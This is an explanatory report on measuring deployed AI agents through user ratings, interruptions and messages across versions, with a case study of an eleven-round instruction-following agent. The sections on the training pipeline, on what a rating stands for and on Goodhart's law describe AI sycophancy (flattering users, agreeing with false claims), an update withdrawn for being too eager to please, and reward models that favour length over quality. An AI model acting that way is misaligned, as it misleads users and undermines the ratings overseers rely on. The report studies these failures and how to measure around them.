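# User feedback and ratings across successive deployments as a measure of an AI agent's quality

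## What user feedback on a deployed agent is and why its trend is watched

Companies that offer an AI assistant often put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside its answers, and from time to time they replace the assistant with a new version. After a year or two they have a series of approval rates, one for each version. If 75% of the ratings for version 4 were thumbs up and version 5 gets 80%, version 5 may well be better. But the five-point rise is evidence of that only if several things are true about the users, their requests, the buttons and the way the team built version 5.

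In this report, an *agent* is an AI system that converses with users or acts on their instructions, such as a chatbot or a program that edits code. A *deployment round* is the period in which one version of the agent serves users before the next replaces it.

Users' judgements reach the team in several forms. *Thumbs feedback* is a one-click positive or negative mark on a response, an action or a conversation. A *post-interaction rating* is a score, or a level of agreement with a statement, that the user gives after the interaction ends. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) collected such ratings for *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* by asking users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for one to five stars in the chat window each time the agent finished working on a command. A *behavioural signal* is something users do that the team reads as a judgement, such as continuing,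 asking for the answer again or interrupting the agent. These signals are plentiful because users produce them without being asked, but the team has to guess what they mean. Someone who stops a coding agent halfway may have spotted a mistake or may have had to leave for a meeting. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such signals did not consistently track satisfaction ratings.

All of these are *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for what the team wants to know. Nobody can directly measure how good version 5 is, so the team looks at its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

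### How version 4 becomes version 5

Some updates change the agent but not its underlying language model. The team rewrites the agent's standing instructions (the system prompt), gives it new tools or changes how it plans. These updates can alter the agent a great deal. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used a single model to make four assistants that behaved very differently, varying only the system prompt.

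Other updates retrain the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The company trains a pre-trained model further on examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The candidate model then goes through offline tests, safety checks and hands-on trials by staff. Finally, the company runs a small A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version over the same period. The pace of updates varies widely. OpenAI made five major updates to one ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, in about a year, while Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding agent that can get a new version every five hours.

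In reinforcement learning, one of the scores often comes from a *reward model*, which the team trains to predict human approval. People judge a sample of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their judgments. It can then score far more responses than people could read, and teams use the scores to train the agent or to choose between candidates. But a reward model can learn to reward anything that correlates with approval in its examples, including features that don't make an answer good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score length, and an agent selected by those scores will write longer answers that are no better.

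### Measuring an agent and training one

A team can use feedback to measure an agent, with people reading the ratings and deciding what to do, or to train it, which changes the agent's behavior to earn better ratings. The same ratings can serve both purposes. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its A/B tests, and it also used them to train the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please.

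The two uses call for different readings of a rising trend. If nobody trained version 5 on thumbs, a rise from 75% to 80% is some evidence about its quality. If the team did train it on thumbs, the rise is what they were training for, and they need separate evidence to tell whether the agent also got better. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) trained an agent on its users' reactions over eleven rounds, so they had other people judge its accuracy after each round.

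Using feedback to measure an agent can overlap with using it to train one. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict how satisfied users were in sessions where nobody left a rating. This is very close to a reward model, but they used it to compare designs more precisely and did not train the agent on it. A team that keeps thumbs-up ratings out of training but always releases the candidate that earns more of them is still optimising for those ratings, only more slowly.

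### Why teams want the signal

The alternatives to user feedback have practical problems. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), an Amazon study of how developers choose between agents, notes that no clean test set captures what live users experience, that a controlled study with people is too slow to run for every candidate, and that the candidates change often. Feedback buttons cost little to run, and they let the agent's own users rate it on whatever they used it for. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a project with eBay, describes such feedback as potentially "cost-effective, scalable, and representative".

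The assumption that rated sessions represent all sessions needs the most care. Users rated only about 5% of interactions in the OpenHands study. The rated sessions contained noticeably more user messages than the unrated ones, though the two groups looked similar on most other features.

The best reason to collect user feedback is probably that it covers real tasks. Coding benchmarks mostly test an agent working alone on a well-specified problem, whereas OpenHands users sent a median of ten messages per session. User preferences can also conflict with benchmark results. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4, both since replaced by newer models. GPT-5 scored higher on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven groups of tasks. This shows that users were responding to something the benchmarks left out, but not that the users were right.

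Users also notice faults that models miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took users' complaints from real conversations and asked models to revise the faulty answers with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed 70% of the problems without the complaint and 89% with it, while the smaller model went from 26% to 53%. The exact figures are unreliable because they come from an automatic grader that agreed only weakly with a human check on the real conversations. A written complaint also carries much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

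### What a rating might stand for

A user's rating could reflect several kinds of quality: task success (whether the agent did what the user asked), accuracy (whether what it told them is true), how pleasant the exchange was, and lasting benefit (whether the user is better off the next week for having used the agent). These often go together, which is why ratings are useful, but an agent can do well on one and poorly on another.

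In *GAUGE*, satisfaction ratings did not indicate whether an agent had completed the customer's task. Three annotators read 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers and rated how satisfying each one was. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of all 150. Real customers might judge success better than annotators reading transcripts, because they find out later whether, for example, a refund arrived. An agent can also get a low rating after doing most of a task. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of computer-using agents with simulated users, one user asked for a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers. The agent met three of the four criteria for the task but was rated two out of five because it offered a list of options instead of a dinner.

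Greater accuracy can lower users' approval of an assistant. Of Naveed and Fain's four assistants, the one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement kept to the truth best when a simulated user pushed back. It scored 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the same model with no special instructions. But people who talked with the more accurate assistant found it less respectful and less satisfying.

Lasting benefit is the hardest thing for a rating to capture because users rate an answer when it arrives. Pipeline Mag's *The AI Feature That Helped Most Got Rated Least Helpful* (2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which a writing assistant that made people work before it helped them led to better essays but lower helpfulness ratings. The article is AI-generated, so it is a weak source.

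The best-known reason these qualities differ is *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It includes agreeing with false claims and assuring people who have behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were afterwards about 10% less willing to repair the conflict than those who talked to the other model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) also report lower willingness in the version published in *Science*, which covers three experiments with 2,405 participants.

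Users do not always reward flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as answers went from critical to mildly supportive, then fell when answers became sycophantic. Naveed and Fain's two deliberately sycophantic assistants did no better with users than the one without special instructions, although that one already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. Frank disagreement seems to have lowered users' approval in their study.

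### Goodhart's law

A proxy that works while people only observe it may stop working once they try to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies his paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney as the first reference to the law. Central banks had chosen measures of the money supply that moved steadily with national income, and had begun targeting them to control inflation. The relationships then broke down, most of all for the measures the banks had targeted. Goodhart wrote that an observed "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's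 Law* that the name now covers several distinct kinds of failure. For thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the worry is that approval tracks quality across the answers an agent ordinarily gives, but not across the answers it learns to give to win approval.

### From a higher rate to a better agent

Getting from "the rate rose from 75% to 80%" to "version 5 is better than version 4" takes five assumptions.

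1. **The count is sound.** Both percentages come from the same formula and the same kind of button, and rest on enough marks. With 200 marks per version, each from a different user, chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in four. With 2,000 it almost never would.
2. **The people who answered are representative.** Failing that, they should at least be unrepresentative in the same way in both rounds. If annoyed users of version 4 clicked thumbs down and annoyed users of version 5 simply leave, the rate goes up.
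3. **The users and tasks are comparable.** Between rounds some people give up on the agent, and others learn what it is good at and stop asking for the rest. Suhr and Artzi put about a fifth of their agent's measured improvement down to users adapting to it.
4. **Ratings track quality.** More precisely, they track the part of quality the team cares about, and the differences between these two versions in particular.
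5. **Nobody has manipulated or optimised the number.** Users have not organised to inflate it, and the team has not trained or selected version 5 to raise it.

If one of these fails, version 5 may still be the better agent, but the rise is no longer good evidence that it is. The errors can also hide progress. For example, a more capable agent may attract harder requests, and its rate may then fall even as it improves.

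Evidence for one assumption does little to support the others. Collecting ten times as many ratings will settle whether the gap between versions is due to chance, but it won't resolve any other doubt. An A/B test helps a great deal by making the users and tasks comparable, but if people in both groups prefer to hear that they are right, the version that tells them so more often will score higher.

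## Choosing which feedback to collect and how to count it

A team can ask users for a judgment or infer one from what they do and write. Asking gets clearer answers, but fewer users respond.

### Asking for a judgment

The earliest time to collect feedback is while the agent is still working. In Suhr and Artzi's eleven-round study, users typed instructions to an agent that collected cards in a 3D game, and could press a good or bad button at any moment as it moved. These marks show roughly where the agent went wrong, which a rating of the whole task can't, but the user has to watch the agent work. Users marked 63.1% of the agent's actions. A commercial product is unlikely to get close to that rate, because these users were paid crowdworkers who had to give feedback on more than 75% of their instructions to qualify for a group with higher bonuses.

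Rating a finished response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes less effort, but people still rarely do it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of their roughly 36,000 turns with it, or 0.6%. Those turns may be unrepresentative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which tracks the monthly positivity rate of thumbs on Claude's answers, warns that people may click mostly when an answer was notably helpful or notably bad. A thumbs-down also doesn't show why the person disliked the answer, which may have been wrong, too long or a refusal.

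Star ratings at the end of a session allow finer distinctions, at least in principle. The largest public example is the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built conversational "socialbots" for Amazon's voice assistant. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) reports hundreds of thousands of ratings from millions of conversations, so most conversations went unrated. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. With that much spread, a team needs roughly 3,500 ratings per version for a good chance of detecting a rise of a tenth of a star. Star ratings can also miss preferences. In five user studies, people gave several bots the same score but had a clear order of preference among them.

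### What the question asks

Alexa asked users to answer "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" with one to five stars. That question suits a contest in social conversation, but it doesn't measure accuracy, so a charming bot that invents football results could score very well. A team that used the same question for a bookkeeping agent would learn whether people liked talking to the agent.

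Suhr and Artzi instead asked players after each game how much they agreed with specific statements, including "The follower completed all the tasks I instructed them to do." This statement covers task success but not speed or manner. Because each statement is about one thing, a team can see which part of users' opinion has changed. However, the survey is longer, and probably fewer people finish it.

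Even so, people don't take such statements literally. In the last round the agent carried out 82.1% of instructions correctly, and over the whole study a game contained about 14 instructions. If mistakes fell at random, about 7% of games would have none. In 59.8% of games, players agreed that the agent had completed all its tasks. Mistakes probably cluster in some games, which would raise the 7%, but players also seem to have been forgiving.

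Amazon's data suggest how much ratings can depend on the question and the choice of raters. Amazon recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to judge how engaging the bots were, and they gave an average of 2.4 stars. Ordinary users, answering the usual question, gave an average of 3. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that people rate more harshly when they scrutinize one quality, but the comparison doesn't prove this because the recruits were also different people. The gap of 0.6 stars is larger than the bots' improvement before the finals, when their average rose from 2.76 to 3.16.

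### Interrupting, restarting, carrying on and leaving

Users interrupt agents much more often than they give a thumbs up or down. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them, and found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns.

An interruption shows that the user wanted the agent to stop, but the agent isn't always plainly at fault. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people stepped in when an agent chose the wrong filter on a website or kept repeating a useless action, which were plainly the agent's mistakes. But they also stepped in when they saw the agent choosing a toothpaste and hadn't yet told it which brand they wanted, and some took over in advance to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo.

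Interruptions also become more frequent as users gain experience. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog summary of a study by Anthropic, new users of Anthropic's coding agent interrupted in 5% of turns and experienced users in 9%. The experienced users were also about twice as likely to let the agent work without approving each step, and stepped in when they saw a reason to. So a product's interruption rate could rise as its users gain experience, even if the agent hasn't changed.

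Restarting is stronger evidence of failure because the user gives something up to do it. In Suhr and Artzi's game, a restart cancelled all queued instructions, and the researchers counted every restarted instruction as a failure. They had also told users to restart sparingly, so the restart rate depended partly on that guidance.

A team can record whether the user continues the conversation after each response. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed AI characters for social chat. One signal Meta used was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a response. That makes some sense for a product people use for entertainment, but someone who asks a coding agent to fix a bug may leave because the agent has fixed it. Among the Google developers, conversations with negative messages ran to about ten turns, positive ones to six and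 neutral ones to four, so a long conversation there was a sign of trouble. Venkatesh and colleagues treated length as a sign of engagement for the socialbots. They knew misunderstandings could also prolong a conversation, but judged the effect negligible after reading a sample.

Whether users return in later weeks is a less ambiguous signal than whether they carry on, but teams learn of it late and don't learn the reason. Nam and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.15) between the tone of developers' messages in one four-week period and whether they used the assistant in the next.

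When an agent produces something, a team can measure how much of it people keep. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote remained in the version the user saved, rising to 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could mean better code or less careful checking.

### Approval and complaint in users' own messages

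People often tell an agent what they think of its last answer while asking for the next one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such remarks into five types. A user may repeat or rephrase the request, point out an error and correct it, point out an error without correcting it, ask for a clarification the answer should have included, or express approval. One of the researchers read 223 usable conversations and found 101 such remarks in 77 of them. Only 9 of the remarks expressed approval.

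In a much larger automatic count, negative remarks outnumbered positive ones by about 15 to 1. Users have more reason to correct an agent than to thank it, because a correction may get them a better answer. A positivity rate computed from messages would therefore be around 6% even for agents that people are happy to keep using, so a team can't compare it with one computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

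Reading every conversation by hand is impractical, so since 2024 researchers have tested how well language models can find feedback in conversations. *Precision* is the share of flagged remarks that really are feedback, and *recall* is the share of real feedback that the model flags. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' extractor flagged 134 remarks, of which 58 were correct, giving a precision of 0.43. There were 101 real cases, giving a recall of 0.58.

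*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) shows that how well a model detects feedback depends heavily on the test. When every message it was given contained feedback, the model recognized 69%. When it had to label every user message after the first in whole conversations, recall fell to 36% and precision was 61%. A team labeling its own logs faces the second task. People don't fully agree on the labels either. Two of the researchers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback at all, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

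Nam and colleagues used a simpler method, having a model rate the tone of each message. It rated about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive, more than 13 times the coverage of thumbs ratings. At first the model often mistook pasted error logs for anger, so the researchers had it separate out the human's words and rate only those. In a hand check of 50 messages from each category, the labels were right for 85% of negative messages, 69% of positive ones and 75% of neutral ones. The neutral figure matters most because three-quarters of all turns got that label. If a quarter of those labels are wrong, the method misses more positive and negative messages than it finds.

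A measure that misses many complaints can still show a trend if it misses the same share each time. Suppose a model flags a share *r* of real complaints and wrongly flags a share *f* of other messages. Any change in the true complaint rate then changes the measured rate by (*r* − *f*) times as much. The measured trend is flatter than the true one, but its direction is right as long as *r* is larger than *f* and neither changes between rounds. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few papers to check whether a model's accuracy stays stable in this way. An agent played a picture-matching game with people over six rounds, and a model classified the players' follow-up messages. The model was right more than 60% of the time, over 90% of the messages it called positive were positive or neutral, and its performance was stable throughout. This is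 encouraging, although people playing a matching game say a much narrower range of things than people at work.

How a study defines negative feedback can affect its results more than how accurately it labels that feedback. Baumann and colleagues report that users pushed back in 45.7% of turns, while Nam and colleagues found negative feeling in 7%, though both studied programmers. Much of the difference probably comes from what they counted. Baumann and colleagues included corrections, rejections and reports of failure, however politely the user put them. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) likewise uses a model to label messages based on what the user wrote and what the agent had just done, not tone alone. It counts a question that casts doubt on the agent's choice as a correction, but doesn't count an answer to the agent's question as pushback. *SWE-Together* (2026), a test with simulated users, gives explicit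 corrections full weight and hints of doubt less weight.

Some complaints have little to do with the agent's quality. In their later study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and 47.9% were classified as applying to everyone. A typical complaint in the remainder comes from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. Praise can also mislead, as Liu and colleagues found that some users praised models for going along with improper requests, sometimes to get them to go further.

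A user's tone is also a weak predictor of the stars they will give. In *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (Kim, Levy and Liu, 2020), annotators listened to Alexa Prize users and scored how satisfied they sounded. The scores had a correlation of 0.28 with the users' own ratings. When the annotators guessed the ratings directly, the correlation was 0.22. Messages and stars evidently reflect different things, so a team should check how well they match in its own product before using one to fill gaps in the other.

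### Three rates from the same clicks

After a team collects ratings, it has to decide what to divide the counts by. Let *N* be the number of responses users could have rated, *U* the number of thumbs up and *D* the number of thumbs down.

- Positivity rate = *U* / (*U* + *D*)
- Positive feedback rate = *U* / *N*, and negative feedback rate = *D* / *N*
- Net rate = (*U* − *D*) / *N*

These can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example.

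| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Thumbs up | 300 | 200 |
| Thumbs down | 100 | 50 |
| Positivity rate | 75% | 80% |
| Positive feedback rate | 3% | 2% |
| Negative feedback rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Net rate | 2% | 1.5% |

Positivity rose five points and complaints halved, but approval fell by a third and the net rate by a quarter. Someone could therefore report the result as good or bad news, without saying anything false, by choosing which of these figures to include.

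The measures disagree because fewer people clicked in round 2, which lowered the net rate even though those who did click were more positive. If each response can have only one mark, the net rate equals the response rate multiplied by (2 × positivity − 1). That gives 4% × 0.5 = 2% in round 1 and 2.5% × 0.6 = 1.5% in round 2.

Some of these changes could be due to chance. If every mark came from a different user, chance alone would produce a gap in positivity this large about one time in seven. The fall in the net rate is borderline, at about one in twenty. The falls in thumbs up and thumbs down are both far too large to be chance. The firmest finding in the table is therefore that people clicked less. Before arguing about quality, the team should find out why, including whether someone moved the buttons.

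Positivity is the better measure if pleased and annoyed users became less willing to click in the same proportion, while the feedback rates are better if opinions changed and willingness to click stayed the same. A team can't tell from the three counts which of these happened, and uneven response rates can distort every figure in the table. The net rate also assumes that one thumbs-down exactly cancels one thumbs-up and that a missing rating counts as zero. If a team publishes *N*, *U* and *D*, readers can calculate whichever rate they trust.

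### Actions, responses, conversations or users

The denominator also depends on what the team counts as one case. Google's developers made about 200 clicks, which marked 0.6% of turns, or about 2% of conversations.

Counting feedback per action or per response helps locate a fault, but it can mislead when comparing versions, because a new version may divide its work differently. Suppose version 4 answers each request in one response, while version 5 uses two because it asks a clarifying question first. If users give as many thumbs-up and thumbs-down per request as before, both rates per response halve, even though users' opinions haven't changed. Counting by conversation or by completed task avoids this. The team then needs a rule for conversations that contain both a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, such as taking the last mark, and it has to choose the rule before it sees the results.

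Counting by user stops a few people from dominating the result. If one annoyed person gives 40 thumbs down and 60 others give one thumbs up each, positivity is 60% by response but 98% by user. Meta's main measure, which Nie and colleagues call engagement breadth, also counts by user. It averages, over everyone in the test group, the share of periods in which each person was active. A second measure, engagement depth, is the average amount of activity among people who were active at all. Depth would rise if a new version drove away casual users, so it is only safe to read alongside breadth.

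The unit also affects the margin of error. *Who's in Charge?* estimates uncertainty by drawing 500 random resamples of the interactions in each period. This works well when the interactions come from different people, but if some users contribute many interactions, the margin will be too narrow, and a team should resample users instead.

### Crediting late feedback

People take time to react, so an agent may have started another action by the time they click. Suhr and Artzi subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of each click to account for this delay, then assigned the click to the action under way at the adjusted time. If an action had several clicks, they added the positives and negatives and kept only the sign of the total.

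More than a third of actions had no mark, often because the user had waited to see where the agent was going and then judged several steps with one click. The researchers therefore gave each unmarked action the mark of the next marked one, if there was one within eight actions. They did not pass back negative marks on the agent's decision to stop. This raised the share of actions with a mark from 63.1% to 82.2%, and in a hand check the share of wrongly credited actions stayed at about 7%.

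They needed to spread the marks for training. For measurement, it is safer to count only the marks people gave, because spreading them raises the feedback rate even though nobody has given more feedback. In chat, the delay is longer and harder to correct. Nie and colleagues noticed that users often skip a clarifying question and give their thumbs-up to the final answer, so the question gets no credit even when it made the answer possible. The simplest remedy is to count the whole conversation as one case.

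### Keeping the instrument the same

Everything that affects whether and how people answer should stay the same from one round to the next, including the wording, the scale, the position of the buttons, and when and how often the request appears. Kim and colleagues note that frequent surveys annoy users, so asking more often may itself lower the score.

The same goes for the model that reads users' messages, and for its instructions. Liu and colleagues ran an older prompt and their own on the same conversations with the same model. Their prompt raised recall from 27% to 36% and lowered precision from 76% to 61%, which implies that it flagged about two-thirds more messages as feedback. A team that switched prompts between versions 4 and 5 would have seen a rise in complaints caused entirely by the prompt.

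Users' habits also change, and a team can't hold them constant. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that negative feedback was less than half as common in a set of conversations from 2019 as in their own newer set, even though the 2019 chatbot made plenty of mistakes. They suggest that people expect more of newer models and talk to them more naturally. If so, complaints in messages could become more common even as agents improve.

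Sometimes a change to the buttons or wording is worth making anyway. The team can then measure its effect by showing the old form to a random half of users and the new form to the other half, with the same version of the agent. For feedback in messages, the team can run the new labelling model over old conversations, if it still has them. *Who's in Charge?* relied on rated conversations for its analysis over time because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones.

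## An agent followed through eleven rounds of deployment

Suhr and Artzi collected users' clicks and survey answers, along with other people's judgments of accuracy, for each of the eleven versions of their agent. At the end, they redeployed the first version alongside the last. The agent was small and played a card game, but these extra measurements show how far users' ratings moved while a separate measure of accuracy was rising.

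### The game and its buttons

Suhr, Yan and colleagues built the game, CerealBar, for an earlier paper, *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (2019), to study how people instruct an automated partner that acts alongside them. Two players, a leader and a follower, walk around a 3D landscape scattered with cards. Stepping on a card selects it, and stepping on it again deselects it. The pair scores a point when exactly three cards are selected and no two share a color, shape or number of symbols. Those three then disappear, three new cards appear elsewhere, and the pair usually gets extra turns.

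Neither player can do well alone. The leader sees the whole map but may take only five steps per turn. The follower may take ten, but sees only what is in front of it and can't reply. So the leader chooses the next set of cards, fetches some of them and types instructions for the follower to fetch the rest. In Suhr and Artzi's study, a paid crowdworker always led and the agent always followed.

Besides the good and bad buttons, the leader had a reboot button, which cancelled all waiting instructions and added a bad mark.

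The agent consisted of ten small neural networks that voted on each step. It did not take earlier instructions into account when following the current one. Before the first round, the researchers trained it on 8,790 instructions from 456 games that people had played with each other.

### From clicks to the next version

Each round of the main experiment had about 300 games. After each one, the researchers retrained the agent from scratch on the original human games plus all the feedback so far, and deployed it in the next round. Over eleven rounds they collected 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions for just under $16,000.

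An action with a net good mark got a reward *r* of +1, and an action with a net bad mark got −1. Every action from the original human games counted as +1. For each action, the training procedure adjusted the networks in the direction

*c* · *r* · ∇ log π(*a* | *x*, *o*)

Here π(*a* | *x*, *o*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a*, given the instruction *x* and what it has observed, *o*. The gradient ∇ is the change to the network's parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A positive reward therefore makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

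The factor *c* is the action's probability under the agent in training divided by its probability under the version that took it, capped at 1. It is always 1 for the human games. The factor makes a bad mark count for less as the agent becomes less likely to repeat the action. Without it, a few bad marks could outweigh everything else, because the gradient of the logarithm can grow without limit as the probability approaches zero.

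Researchers have since applied similar ideas to agents built on large language models. *Learning on the Job*, a 2026 paper, keeps the model's weights fixed and has the agent store what it learns in a memory. The agent was told only whether it got each task right or wrong, and its success rate on a set of banking tasks rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without the memory. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) also tests whether an agent that learns from its deployed tasks keeps its general abilities. Both papers rely on benchmarks, so neither shows how a population of real users changes as the agent changes.

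### How the researchers judged accuracy

Nobody had recorded what a correct response to each instruction would have been, so Suhr and Artzi couldn't compute accuracy automatically. They sampled 800 completed instructions per round and paid crowdworkers to judge them. Each judge saw the instruction, an animation of what the agent did and a list of the cards it reached, then decided whether the agent had followed the instruction correctly and picked out any errors from a fixed list. The researchers collected three judgments each for about a fifth of the instructions, and only 3.6% of those instructions ended without a consensus.

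Completed instructions alone would make the agent look too good, because players mostly rebooted it when it was going wrong. The researchers therefore counted every rebooted instruction as a failure:

accuracy = (judged correct ÷ judged) × (completed ÷ (completed + rebooted))

In the first round, players rebooted 15.2% of instructions, so the second factor was about 0.85. The reported accuracy of 66.7% implies that the judges approved roughly 79% of the completed instructions they saw. By the last round, the reboot rate had fallen to 8.7% and accuracy had risen to 82.1%, which implies an approval rate of about 90%. Around a third of the rise in accuracy came from the fall in reboots, and the rest came from the judges approving a larger share of completed instructions.

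The accuracy measure isn't fully independent of users, because it depends partly on when they press the reboot button. The resulting error is probably small, though. If players had simply grown more patient and let bad runs finish, the judges would have marked those runs wrong, and accuracy would have been about the same. The formula is wrong only when a player reboots an agent that would have succeeded, and Suhr and Artzi say that reboots nearly always reflected a mistake. If one rebooted instruction in ten would have succeeded, true accuracy would be 1.5 points higher in the first round and 0.9 points higher in the last.

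The judges came from the pool of expert players, which people could join only by scoring points and giving plenty of feedback. They understood the game well, but they may have learned to excuse the same faults as the players whose opinions they were supposed to check.

### The trends side by side

| Measure | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (instructions followed correctly) | 66.7% | 82.1% |
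| Actions marked good | 44.9% | 60.3% |
| Actions marked bad | 10.1% | 4.7% |
| Instructions rebooted | 15.2% | 8.7% |
| Games whose leader agreed that the agent completed all its tasks | 27.7% | 59.8% |
| Average score per game | 3.3 | 5.3 |

Every measure improved, but by very different amounts. In the survey, agreement that the agent had completed all its tasks more than doubled, while accuracy rose by less than a quarter of its starting value. A team that had only the survey might have concluded that its agent was twice as good.

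The survey statement covers a whole game, so a modest drop in mistakes per instruction can greatly raise the number of games that seem to go well. Similarly, in the picture-matching study by Chen and colleagues, the best agent's success rate over whole games rose from 31% to 82%, while the share of single turns on which it did exactly what a human would have done rose only from 31% to 53%.

Accuracy and the share of actions marked good both rose by 15.4 points, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that good marks track accuracy exactly. Players marked 55% of actions in the first round and 65% in the last, and this increase accounts for roughly half of the rise in good marks. The rest came from a rise in the positivity rate, the share of marks that were good, from about 82% to 93%.

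The measures look more alike when they count failures. Instructions that the agent got wrong fell by 46%, reboots by 43% and bad marks by 53%. Games in which the player did not agree that every task was done fell by 44%. This similarity is limited evidence because it comes from a single agent in a single game. The measures also overlap, since each reboot lowers accuracy, raises the reboot rate and adds a bad mark. If the agent took about as many actions per instruction as human followers did in the 2019 games, reboots accounted for at most about a fifth of the bad marks, so the overlap explains only part of the agreement.

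Players' survey ratings improved for the statement "The follower executed my instructions efficiently, using the minimum number of steps required", as they did for the other statements. But Suhr and Artzi report that the judges found unnecessary steps in 5.8% of instructions in the first round and 6.3% in the last. The other errors on the list became much rarer. For example, the agent selected a wrong card in 11.4% of instructions in the first round and 4.6% in the last.

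Players may have rated the agent as more efficient because it was getting better at everything else. Or they may really have seen less wandering as reboots became rarer, since some of the worst wandering presumably ended in a reboot. The judges would have missed that change because they saw only completed instructions. Either way, a team that relied on the survey would have thought it had fixed a fault that was as common as before in completed instructions.

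When the researchers examined cards that the last versions of the agent failed to pick up, they traced more than a third of the errors to badly written instructions rather than to the agent itself.

Accuracy began to level off after the sixth round. Suhr and Artzi suspect that the small networks had reached their limit. They also ran each version on a fixed set of instructions from games between people, where nobody could adapt to the agent. The agent scored zero if it ended with the wrong cards selected and 1 ÷ (1 + *d*) otherwise, where *d* is the distance between where it and the human follower stopped. The average rose from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4 on a scale of 100. Training on feedback had therefore improved the agent even on instructions written for human partners, though we can't tell from this score how much of the 15.4-point gain with live players was due to the agent.

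### Bringing back the first agent

Players' instructions also changed over the eleven rounds, in ways that would help even an agent that had not improved. The share that named a single card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%, and the share that named several fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. Instructions with several cards are harder, and one error can spoil the steps after it. Players also mentioned landmarks such as trees and ponds less often.

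At the same time, players left more of the walking to the agent. For each set of cards, the agent's steps rose from 14.8 to 15.3, while the player's fell from 10.0 to 8.9.

Players' instructions stayed about 8.6 words long. Players may have simplified their language from the start. In the 2019 study by Suhr and colleagues, leaders wrote 12.3 words per instruction for human followers but only 8.5 for an automated one.

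To separate the agent's progress from the players', Suhr and Artzi ran the first and last versions at the same time, assigning them to games at random and not telling players which one they had. This gave 571 more games, with 7,784 instructions. Judges assessed 400 instructions for each version.

The first agent, unchanged, now scored 70.4% instead of 66.7%, and the last scored 83.6%. Of the 16.9-point rise from 66.7% to 83.6%, 3.7 points therefore came from the players and 13.2 from the agent. The researchers put the players' share at roughly 20%.

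That share is quite uncertain. With 400 judged instructions in one sample and 800 in the other, the 3.7 points have a margin of error of more than four points either way, so chance alone might explain them. The 13.2-point gap has a similar margin but is too large for chance to plausibly explain. A second experiment gives some support to the estimate for the players. Its main starting agent, trained on the same human games, scored 70.6% in its first round, almost the same as the old agent on its return, as one would expect if many of the players were experienced by then.

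The comparison can also overstate how much the agent improved. By the end, players had got used to the later versions and may have learned to write instructions that suited those versions. This would help the last agent more than the first, and the 13.2 points include any such benefit.

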